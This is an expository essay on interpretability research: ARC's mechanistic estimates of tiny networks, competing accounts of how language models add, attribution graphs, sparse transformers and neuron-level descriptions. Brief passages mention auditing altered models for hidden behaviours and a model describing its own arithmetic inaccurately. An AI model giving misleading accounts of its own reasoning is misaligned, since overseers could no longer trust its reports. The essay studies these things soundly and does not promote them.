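ARC now calls this a mechanistic estimate, meaning one deduced from the weights rather than inferred from a sample of outputs. The small XOR network, ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), is a simple example. If x and y are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a standard formula gives the average of each ReLU term without running the network. The network's average output is then 0.564 − 2 × 0.200, or about 0.165. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.004.

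A mechanistic method may run the network on some inputs, but it must not use the results as evidence about other inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a network that takes n bits, where a simple argument from the weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would return 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would also give 1. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, but the method may use the other inputs' outputs only if it has that explanation.

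ARC's reason for the rule is that samples are a poor guide to rare events, even when a hundred tests out of a hundred agree. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one such event by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. This method works only if the conditions are independent, and knowing that they are requires understanding the network.

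The boundary is still vague. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, extends the rule to the network's parts and to anything calculated from them, but says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

### Scoring an explanation

One of the two ways ARC scores mechanistic estimates is to compare them with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. If an estimate takes as long as N random runs of the network, its squared error should be no larger than that of the average of those runs. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that this is always possible given a suitable explanation not much longer than the list of weights.

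An explanation could meet this demand by just stating the network's average output. ARC therefore asks for good estimates on questions about the network chosen at random from a range too large for every answer to be written down. The explanation does not have to be readable. *Competing with sampling* predicts that explanations of most networks will be too complicated for people to understand, and that a computer program will use them to produce the estimates.

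The other way is surprise accounting, which measures an explanation in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The total for an explanation is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The surprise of an explanation is the number of facts about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and returns "true" for all 256 combinations.

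| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which returns "true" for three quarters of random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

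The last explanation shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers. One of them must therefore be "true", so an OR gate that combines them will always return "true".

ARC says that someone fully understands a trained network when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network. Roughly, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights would perform as well, training has supplied 40 bits. If the total surprise is higher than that, the explanation still attributes to chance something that has a reason.

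### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing these ideas. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and return the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these reads two numbers, x and then y, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has two hidden units, A and B, which change with each number it reads. After rescaling the units, which leaves the function unchanged, we can write the network like this:

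After x: A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(−x)

After y: A′ = ReLU(y − aA + bB) and B′ = ReLU(−y + cA − dB)

Score for "second position" minus score for "first position": D = qB′ − pA′

All the letters for weights stand for positive numbers. In the trained network, a and d are at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. D should be positive when x is larger than y, because the right answer is then "second position", and negative when y is larger.

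If a, b, c and d were all exactly 1, A′ would be ReLU(y − x) and B′ would be ReLU(x − y), and the network would never be wrong. ARC used this to build a perfect version by hand. For the input (3, 5), A′ is 2 and B′ is 0, so D is negative and the network correctly returns the position of the 3.

With the trained weights, D follows a different linear formula in each of six regions:

| x | y | D | Is the answer right? |
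|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below ax | q(cx − y) | Always |
| Positive | Between ax and cx | (ap + cq)x − (p + q)y | Almost always |
| Positive | Above cx | p(ax − y) | Always |
| Negative | Above dx | p(bx − y) | Always |
| Negative | Between bx and dx | (bp + dq)x − (p + q)y | Almost always |
| Negative | Below bx | q(dx − y) | Always |

The line y = x, where the right answer changes, runs through the two "between" regions. The network's answer changes where D is 0. The two lines would coincide if the number multiplying x were exactly p + q. In the trained network, it is within about 1 part in 2,048 of p + q. If it were larger than p + q by exactly that much, the network would get (1, 1.0003) wrong, because D would be slightly positive although y is larger.

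The error rate follows from the angle between the two lines. Near a slope of 1, changing the slope by 1/2,048 turns a line by half that amount, 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong in two slivers of this width, one for positive x and one for negative x, which add up to 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and inputs drawn from bell curves are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. So the predicted error rate is

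1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The estimate takes only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

ARC's surprise accounting for this explanation goes as follows:

- The signs of the ten parameters, and whether each of a, b, c and d is larger or smaller than 1: 14 bits.
- Which of the two numbers multiplying x and y is larger in each of the four regions where the network is always right: 4 bits.
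- The near-equality of these numbers in the other two regions, to 1 part in 2¹¹ each time: 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, with almost no surprise remaining. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization, since training probably had to make the numbers in the "between" regions nearly equal. It is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. One could argue for 36 bits instead, because according to the formulas in the table, the 4 bits on the second line follow from the sizes of a, b, c and d, which the first line already includes. The difference is too small to change ARC's conclusion.

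We also know exactly which function this network computes. The six formulas give D for every pair of real numbers and show where the mistakes are. This works because there are so few regions. The number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks, and an explanation that covered them one by one would soon contain more bits of surprise than the weights take up.

### From 32 parameters to 432

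The next network ARC studied has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even for a network this small, checking every region would be an inadequate explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries between parts of the network to avoid repeating similar checks. The resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

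The third network has 16 hidden units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It is still tiny, with 432 parameters, but ARC does not understand it in the same sense.

Some of its parts are clear. Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far, or 0 if all the numbers are negative. When the network reads a new number x, they change approximately like this:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

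new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Suppose the list begins 3, 1, 5. After the 3, neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 4 is 3. After the 1, neuron 2 is 3 and neuron 4 is 0. After the 5, neuron 2 is still 3 and neuron 4 is 2. Neuron 2 now holds the largest of the earlier numbers, neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, and their sum is the largest number so far.

Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number so far and the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 ignores the one before that. Leaving out one number is useful for this task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 5, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 5 and 9.

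ARC built a network by hand that forms all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. This does not show how the trained network does the task, because the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons while the trained one has only 16, and ARC could not match most of those 16 to neurons in the hand-built version. ARC had worked out five of the trained neurons, and most of the other 11 have many more connections. The formulas for the five are approximate, and ARC had no account of how their errors affect the answer.

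ARC challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to match, because running the network on 10,000 random lists typically gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered versions of the network.

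Several readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the largest and second-largest numbers so far account for 99.2% of the variation in neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, if the weights on these two numbers depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

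In another analysis, setting every input number except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%. Ablating almost any neuron reduced the accuracy sharply, so the network does not seem to have redundant neurons. Martin Keane described the hidden state as moving along a spiral, where its position records how long ago a number appeared. A smaller shift distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

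Someone replied to ask whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLU units are active at each point, so the remaining steps can be combined into a single linear map for each pair of positions. This is progress on lists with two nonzero numbers. But the network makes no mistakes on those lists, so its errors on ordinary lists must depend on the smaller numbers, which the simplification removes. An estimate of the 95.3% would have to account for those smaller numbers.

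### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of activations in each layer. The simplest version tracks averages and variances. More detailed versions also track how two, three or four activations vary together, which takes longer but is more accurate in wide networks.

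In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Most sets of 5,695 samples would contain no such event.

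Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, sampling takes more computation than their method by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof is for polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, and averages over random weights. A particular trained network may be very different from a random one, because training gives its weights structure that the method ignores. They suggest splitting trained weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work.

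Later in 2026, ARC launched a contest to improve the estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers. According to the announcement, designing good methods for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models". The ARC researcher writes in the overview that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it in an estimate.

### Is full understanding too much to ask?

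ARC's standard of full understanding requires an explanation of why a network is as accurate as it is, which is too strict a condition for knowing which function the network computes. Someone who has run the circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates on all 256 inputs knows for certain that it always returns "true". In surprise accounting, this person has explained nothing, and the total is still 256 bits. Similarly, a table of all 12,769 answers of the network that adds mod 113 shows which function the network computes without explaining why it is accurate.

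Explaining an average is also not always sufficient, because the average can be easy to explain when the function is not. Countless other functions share the XOR network's average output of 0.165. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash, ARC does not expect any explanation to do better than treating the circuit's outputs as random. That would give excellent estimates of averages, but Alex would not have learned from it that the puzzle network computes MD5, let alone which words the network tests for.

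Accuracy also depends on the target. If the makers of the 432-parameter network had wanted it to find something other than the second-largest number, they would have a different accuracy to explain.

Still, asking for an estimate is useful because having to calculate it from the weights exposes whatever an explanation is missing. The inputs to the AlgZoo networks are lists of real numbers, so nobody can check them all, and a partial explanation can look more complete than it is. For example, a formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variation in four neurons sounds like a nearly finished explanation until someone tries to use it to calculate how often the network is right.

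ARC now concentrates on comparing the estimate with sampling, which is a more modest test than full understanding and is close to the condition of usability. If an explanation of the 432-parameter network can't give the network's accuracy with as little compute as random runs, it adds nothing on that question, though it may still be useful for others. ARC knows enough about neurons 2 and 4, for example, to predict that the network could no longer update its running maximum without neuron 4.

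ARC argues that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by its executive director, gives an example of how far away that is. Anyone can generate simple math problems and measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can deduce the rate from the model's weights. The director thinks an explanation very likely exists, but sees a less than 50% chance that such explanations are practical to find. The post puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%.

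## What do current methods show about the functions of large language models?

A large language model accepts any text up to some maximum length, so a complete claim about its function would have to cover every such text. Nobody can list them all, and nobody has a rule that gives the right output for each. ARC could say how often its 432-parameter network was wrong because "the position of the second-largest number" defines the right answer for every list. A language model's first training labels are the tokens that came next in text people wrote. The same opening words may have had several continuations, and most possible texts have never had any. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see complexity rather than opacity as the main obstacle to a theory of such networks. Researchers can inspect every training example and still have no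 simple way to characterize the data.

A description of a language model can be exact even where there is no right answer, because exactness means matching the model's actual outputs. But without a right answer, good descriptions are harder to guess, and "error rate" is undefined until someone chooses a set of texts and a standard. Researchers therefore tend to study small parts of the domain that have their own standard of correctness, such as addition. Three teams have given different accounts of how language models add.

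### Many rough rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by recalling memorized answers. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and used interchange interventions between pairs of prompts to find the parts that matter. A few attention heads (six for addition) bring the two numbers and the operation together at the last position in the text. From about the sixteenth of Llama3-8B's 32 layers onward, neurons at that position raise the score of the right answer. The 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, are enough to do this.

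Most of these neurons follow a simple pattern, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Several neurons together determine the answer. For 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the score of every number from 90 to 99 and another the score of every number ending in 5, so only 95 would get both increases.

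The researchers used a program to match neurons with heuristics. If a heuristic covered 500 prompts, for example, the program listed the 500 prompts on which the neuron was most active or contributed most, and accepted the match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. It found a match for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic cut accuracy on the prompts that heuristic covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other prompts.

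Nikankin and colleagues report that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure is based on the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, rescaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a model with every part ablated gets 0. It is therefore not the share of answers the circuit gets right. If the ratio with everything ablated were 0, a circuit that gave the right answer a score of 19.2 and its top answer, a wrong one, a score of 20 would still get 0.96. The test also used only prompts that the model gets right.

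An exact description would also have to cover the model's mistakes. The researchers expected to find fewer matching neurons for problems that the model gets wrong, but on average they found more. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly smaller for those problems. These findings are far from enough to predict which sums the model will get wrong, so the account explains the model's mechanism better than it specifies the exact function.

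### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third, Llama3.1-8B. They propose that these models use a version of the clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues found in a small network for modular addition. Each number has a position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and also a position along a line. A circle and a line together make a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their turns around each circle:

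| Circle repeats every | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Total, without whole turns | What this says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | It ends in 95 |

If the model's values were perfectly precise, the last circle, which repeats every 100, would be enough to distinguish the whole numbers from 0 to 99. But neighboring numbers are only a hundredth of a turn apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are a tenth of a turn apart on the circle that repeats every 10, so noise is less likely to confuse them. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which are at the same point on the last circle.

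To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, then changed the first number and restored the original number's internal state. This raised the original answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Restoring only the part of that state captured by the helix, which uses nine coordinates, raised the score by 7.21. A general-purpose summary with the same number of coordinates raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on some other tasks, including division, so the model probably stores more about a number than the helix captures.

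In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for the answer, and layers 19 to 27 seem to convert it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark have good evidence for the inputs and output of the addition, but they could not isolate how the first group of layers adds the numbers by combining their two helices. They suspect that these layers use the trigonometric identities behind the clock algorithm, but other procedures, such as the pizza algorithm, could produce the same result.

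Researchers can learn a model's answers to small sums without either account, by running every sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and GPT-J 80.5%. For a fixed prompt, the resulting table of answers is exact, but it covers very little of the model's domain. When Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and gave no instructions before the sum, GPT-J got only 23% right. A claim that GPT-J can add therefore needs to specify the range of numbers and the prompt.

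### Tracing a single prompt

In March 2025 Anthropic published the third account, for its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Its method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the model influence one another on one prompt. Anthropic's researchers build one as follows:

1. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's neuron layers with a large set of learned features, of which only a few are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features.
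2. They put these features in place of the neuron layers. The result is a replacement model, which behaves only roughly like the original. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement gave the same top token about half the time.
3. They choose a prompt, run the original model on it, and copy its attention proportions into the replacement.
4. Wherever the features' output differs from the original layer's, they add the difference as an error term. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt.
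5. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They drop the weak connections, group similar features, and label them by looking at the texts that activate them.
6. They turn some of the features up or down in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The evidence for the features comes from step 6 and from how little of the output depends on error terms. The exact match in step 4 is not evidence for them, because the error terms fill any gap between the features and the layer's output without explaining it. For example, if a layer outputs 10 and the features supply 7, the error term is 3, and if the layer outputs 5 on another prompt and the features supply 9, the error term is −4.

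For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the answer, and the other computes its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the second settles it as 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own account is poor evidence of its mechanism.

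A graph for one prompt can show which active features contributed to one output, and interventions can confirm this, but a function covers many inputs, and another sum might depend on other features. The graph also doesn't explain why the attention heads copied from where they did, because step 3 takes the proportions as given, and it omits inactive features that would have mattered if the prompt had been slightly different. For addition, Anthropic also plotted when each feature was active across all sums of two numbers below 100. It found some of the same features active in text with no explicit sum, such as a citation in which the year follows from a journal's volume number. Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

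It is also unclear how much a learned feature reveals about the original model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues propose testing every explanation against a definite alternative. For example, one could test an attribution graph by applying the same procedure to a random network and checking whether the resulting graph looks just as convincing.

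### Whether the three accounts conflict

The accounts overlap a good deal at the level of single neurons. A neuron that is active when the answer ends in 5 follows a wave that peaks at 5, 15, 25 and so on. A neuron that is active for a range of answers fits part of a slower wave, or the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a sum of such waves to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism. Anthropic's two paths show a similar split in a different model, with one computing the last digit and the other the rough size.

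The two accounts differ on how the parts combine. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules that separately raise the scores of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a sequence in which the model first forms a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. These accounts make different predictions. If the sum has its own representation, copying it from one run into a second should make the model give the first run's answer, even though the second run's input numbers are unchanged. Kantamneni and Tegmark have evidence of this kind, since nine coordinates for the sum restore much of the right answer's score. However, many separate rules could together produce a pattern that looks like a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that would decide between the accounts.

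Both could also be partly right. The helix for the answer has less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods a model combines. Whether "several methods" differs from "a collection of heuristics" depends partly on how the terms are defined. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field first needs a clearer account of what counts as a computation in a network.

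### Models trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the models instead of the method used to study them. They trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

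For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model stayed at its average activation. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, the researchers ablated only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

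The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes, which are neurons or other single channels, and nine connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. This is a complete algorithm that a person can follow, and it meets the condition of mechanism better than anything known about addition in language models. But it explains only how the model closes quotation marks. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the 32 outside the circuit may matter in other text.

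A second circuit shows how knowing a model's mechanism can help predict its errors. The model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.1, so the model closes it with only one bracket.

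Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then found it in the full model and in ordinary models of similar ability. Someone who had tested only short lists would probably have said that the model counts how deeply a list is nested. That description is wrong for long lists, and the circuit explains why. In this case, knowing the mechanism made the description more exact and more usable.

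Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. They have not managed to scale the approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also trained sparse models to imitate ordinary models layer by layer, so that the sparse models could help explain the ordinary ones, but these results are preliminary.

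A circuit found for one task doesn't show what its weights do on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore studies single weights across samples of all the text a model was trained on. For each weight, a language model wrote up to 100 short programs to pick out the positions in a text where the weight matters. The researchers then set the weight to zero everywhere except at those positions. If removing the weight entirely raises the loss by 0.010, and keeping it only at the chosen positions leaves a rise of 0.002, the program recovers 80% of the effect. In a second test, they kept the weight only outside the chosen positions, which should recover almost nothing. To pass, a program had to recover at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and pick out no more than half of all positions.

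| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

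In Pythia, 12% of the nonzero weights seemed to have an explanation at first, but almost none of these explanations survived the strictest test. The surviving explanations are well supported, but they cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases, so even a full set would not specify the model's outputs.

### Describing neurons one at a time

Many researchers stopped using single neurons as their unit of analysis because a neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Methods such as Anthropic's therefore begin by training a second network to extract features. Opinion has recently shifted. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits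 can be traced through the original neurons, which are as sparse a set of units as learned features.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the strongest claim in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and modern model designs.

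Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the 90% too literally, since the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He regards this as natural growth, which is plausible because he could watch it happen during training. If nobody has followed a neuron's history, one can make almost any two of its uses look related after the fact, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts something new.

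Goodfire's technical paper of November 2026 includes such tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the groups chosen for each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers scored in several ways:

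- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Using the predicted values in place of the real ones undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
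- **Writing new text.** Agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is impressive, because a description that only summarized known examples would probably not lead to stronger ones. The first test is easier than it sounds, because random text is seldom related to a given neuron, so "names of US states" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". Accuracy on an even mixture of passages can also mislead when the neuron is rarely active. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages activate a neuron, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. It will flag 95 of the passages that activate the neuron and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about one in six flagged passages will activate the neuron.

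A small rise in average loss can also hide large changes. If the loss per token was 2, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058. Every token might be slightly harder to predict, or the loss might rise by 5.8 on one token in 100 and stay the same on the rest. In the second case, the model would give the affected tokens about 1/330 of their former probability.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questions what Goodfire's figure implies for other models. The 92.2% leaves out a group of neurons that every token passes through, which Goodfire left untouched. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although 12% would have been enough if all of them had been ranked together. inneratom-ai then tested 23 models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

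| Model family | Range of sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Describing the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs for a single token would take more than five million words, at 20 words per neuron. Each description could still be correct, so this length does not refute Cammarata's claim. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90% figure.

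Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for nonsense, for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, or for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. People want to understand models partly to predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text may miss the cases that matter most. The 3/n rule is limited in the same way, because its bound applies only to text like the text tested.

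*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, partly supports Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. It raises the score of "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so no single description contains a whole fact.

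Such descriptions are already somewhat useful. In Part 2 of the same work, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. These results count toward usability for particular questions about a model, but they do not show that anyone could use the descriptions to work out what the model will output.

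### From the parts to the whole

Perfect descriptions of every neuron would still not determine which function a network computes, because the function also depends on the connections between neurons. In the XOR network, unit A counts the ones in the input and unit B is active only when both bits are 1. The output A − 2B gives XOR, but with the same two units, A − B gives OR and B alone gives AND. The descriptions of A and B leave out these output weights. A language model has billions of weights, and listing them leads back to the original problem of a specification that nobody can use.

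Errors in the descriptions also add up. Suppose a computation has 100 steps in a chain, the description of each step is right for 99% of inputs, and the errors are independent. All 100 descriptions are then right for only about 37% of inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰). For all of them to be right for 99% of inputs, each would have to be right for about 99.99%.

The errors may not be independent, and the result could then be much better or much worse. If all 100 descriptions fail on the same 1% of inputs, the whole chain is right for the other 99%, but if each fails on a different 1%, every input has an error somewhere in the chain. An early error can also give later steps values they would never receive in ordinary use, and nobody has tested the later descriptions on such values.

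A mistake about one step does not always lead to a wrong output. In the heuristics account of addition, several neurons raise the right answer's score, so a mistake about one of them may make no difference. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small error about one neuron can change the top token, just as a rounding error can.

Researchers can measure the combined effect by replacing many parts with their descriptions at the same time and comparing the output with the original model's. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this for sums of two numbers below 100. When they kept 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, and held the others at their averages, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They had a formula for every neuron they kept, but when they replaced those neurons' inputs with the fitted waves, the model did only about three quarters as well as it had with the real values. Goodfire's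 73% is for simulating one neuron while the rest of the model runs as usual, so it doesn't show how well the model would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once.

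## Does the standard for knowing depend on what the knowledge is for?

Shone and Dunlap's descriptions of neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in language models, but nobody could use them to work out what a model would output. Everyday knowledge can also be good enough for one purpose and not for another. In an example from Moyer and Syrett (2018), someone asks Mary where to find coffee. When the person just wants a cup, Mary knows the answer if she can name one good place nearby. A food blogger reviewing the local coffee scene needs her to name every good place, and might deny that she knows where to find coffee if she can name only one.

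Some philosophers think Mary knows in only one of the two cases, while others think the cases differ only in whether it is helpful to say that she knows.

### Knowing who and knowing which

Steven Boër and William Lycan argue in *Knowing Who* (1986) that whether someone knows who a person is depends on the interests and purposes of the person attributing the knowledge, as Brogaard (2009) explains in *What Mary Did Yesterday*. Lois Lane knows who Clark Kent is when the subject is her office, but not when the subject is Superman. A woman may not even know who she herself is if she is the rightful heir to the Swedish throne without realizing it. Parent (2015) extends this view to knowing what something is in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*.

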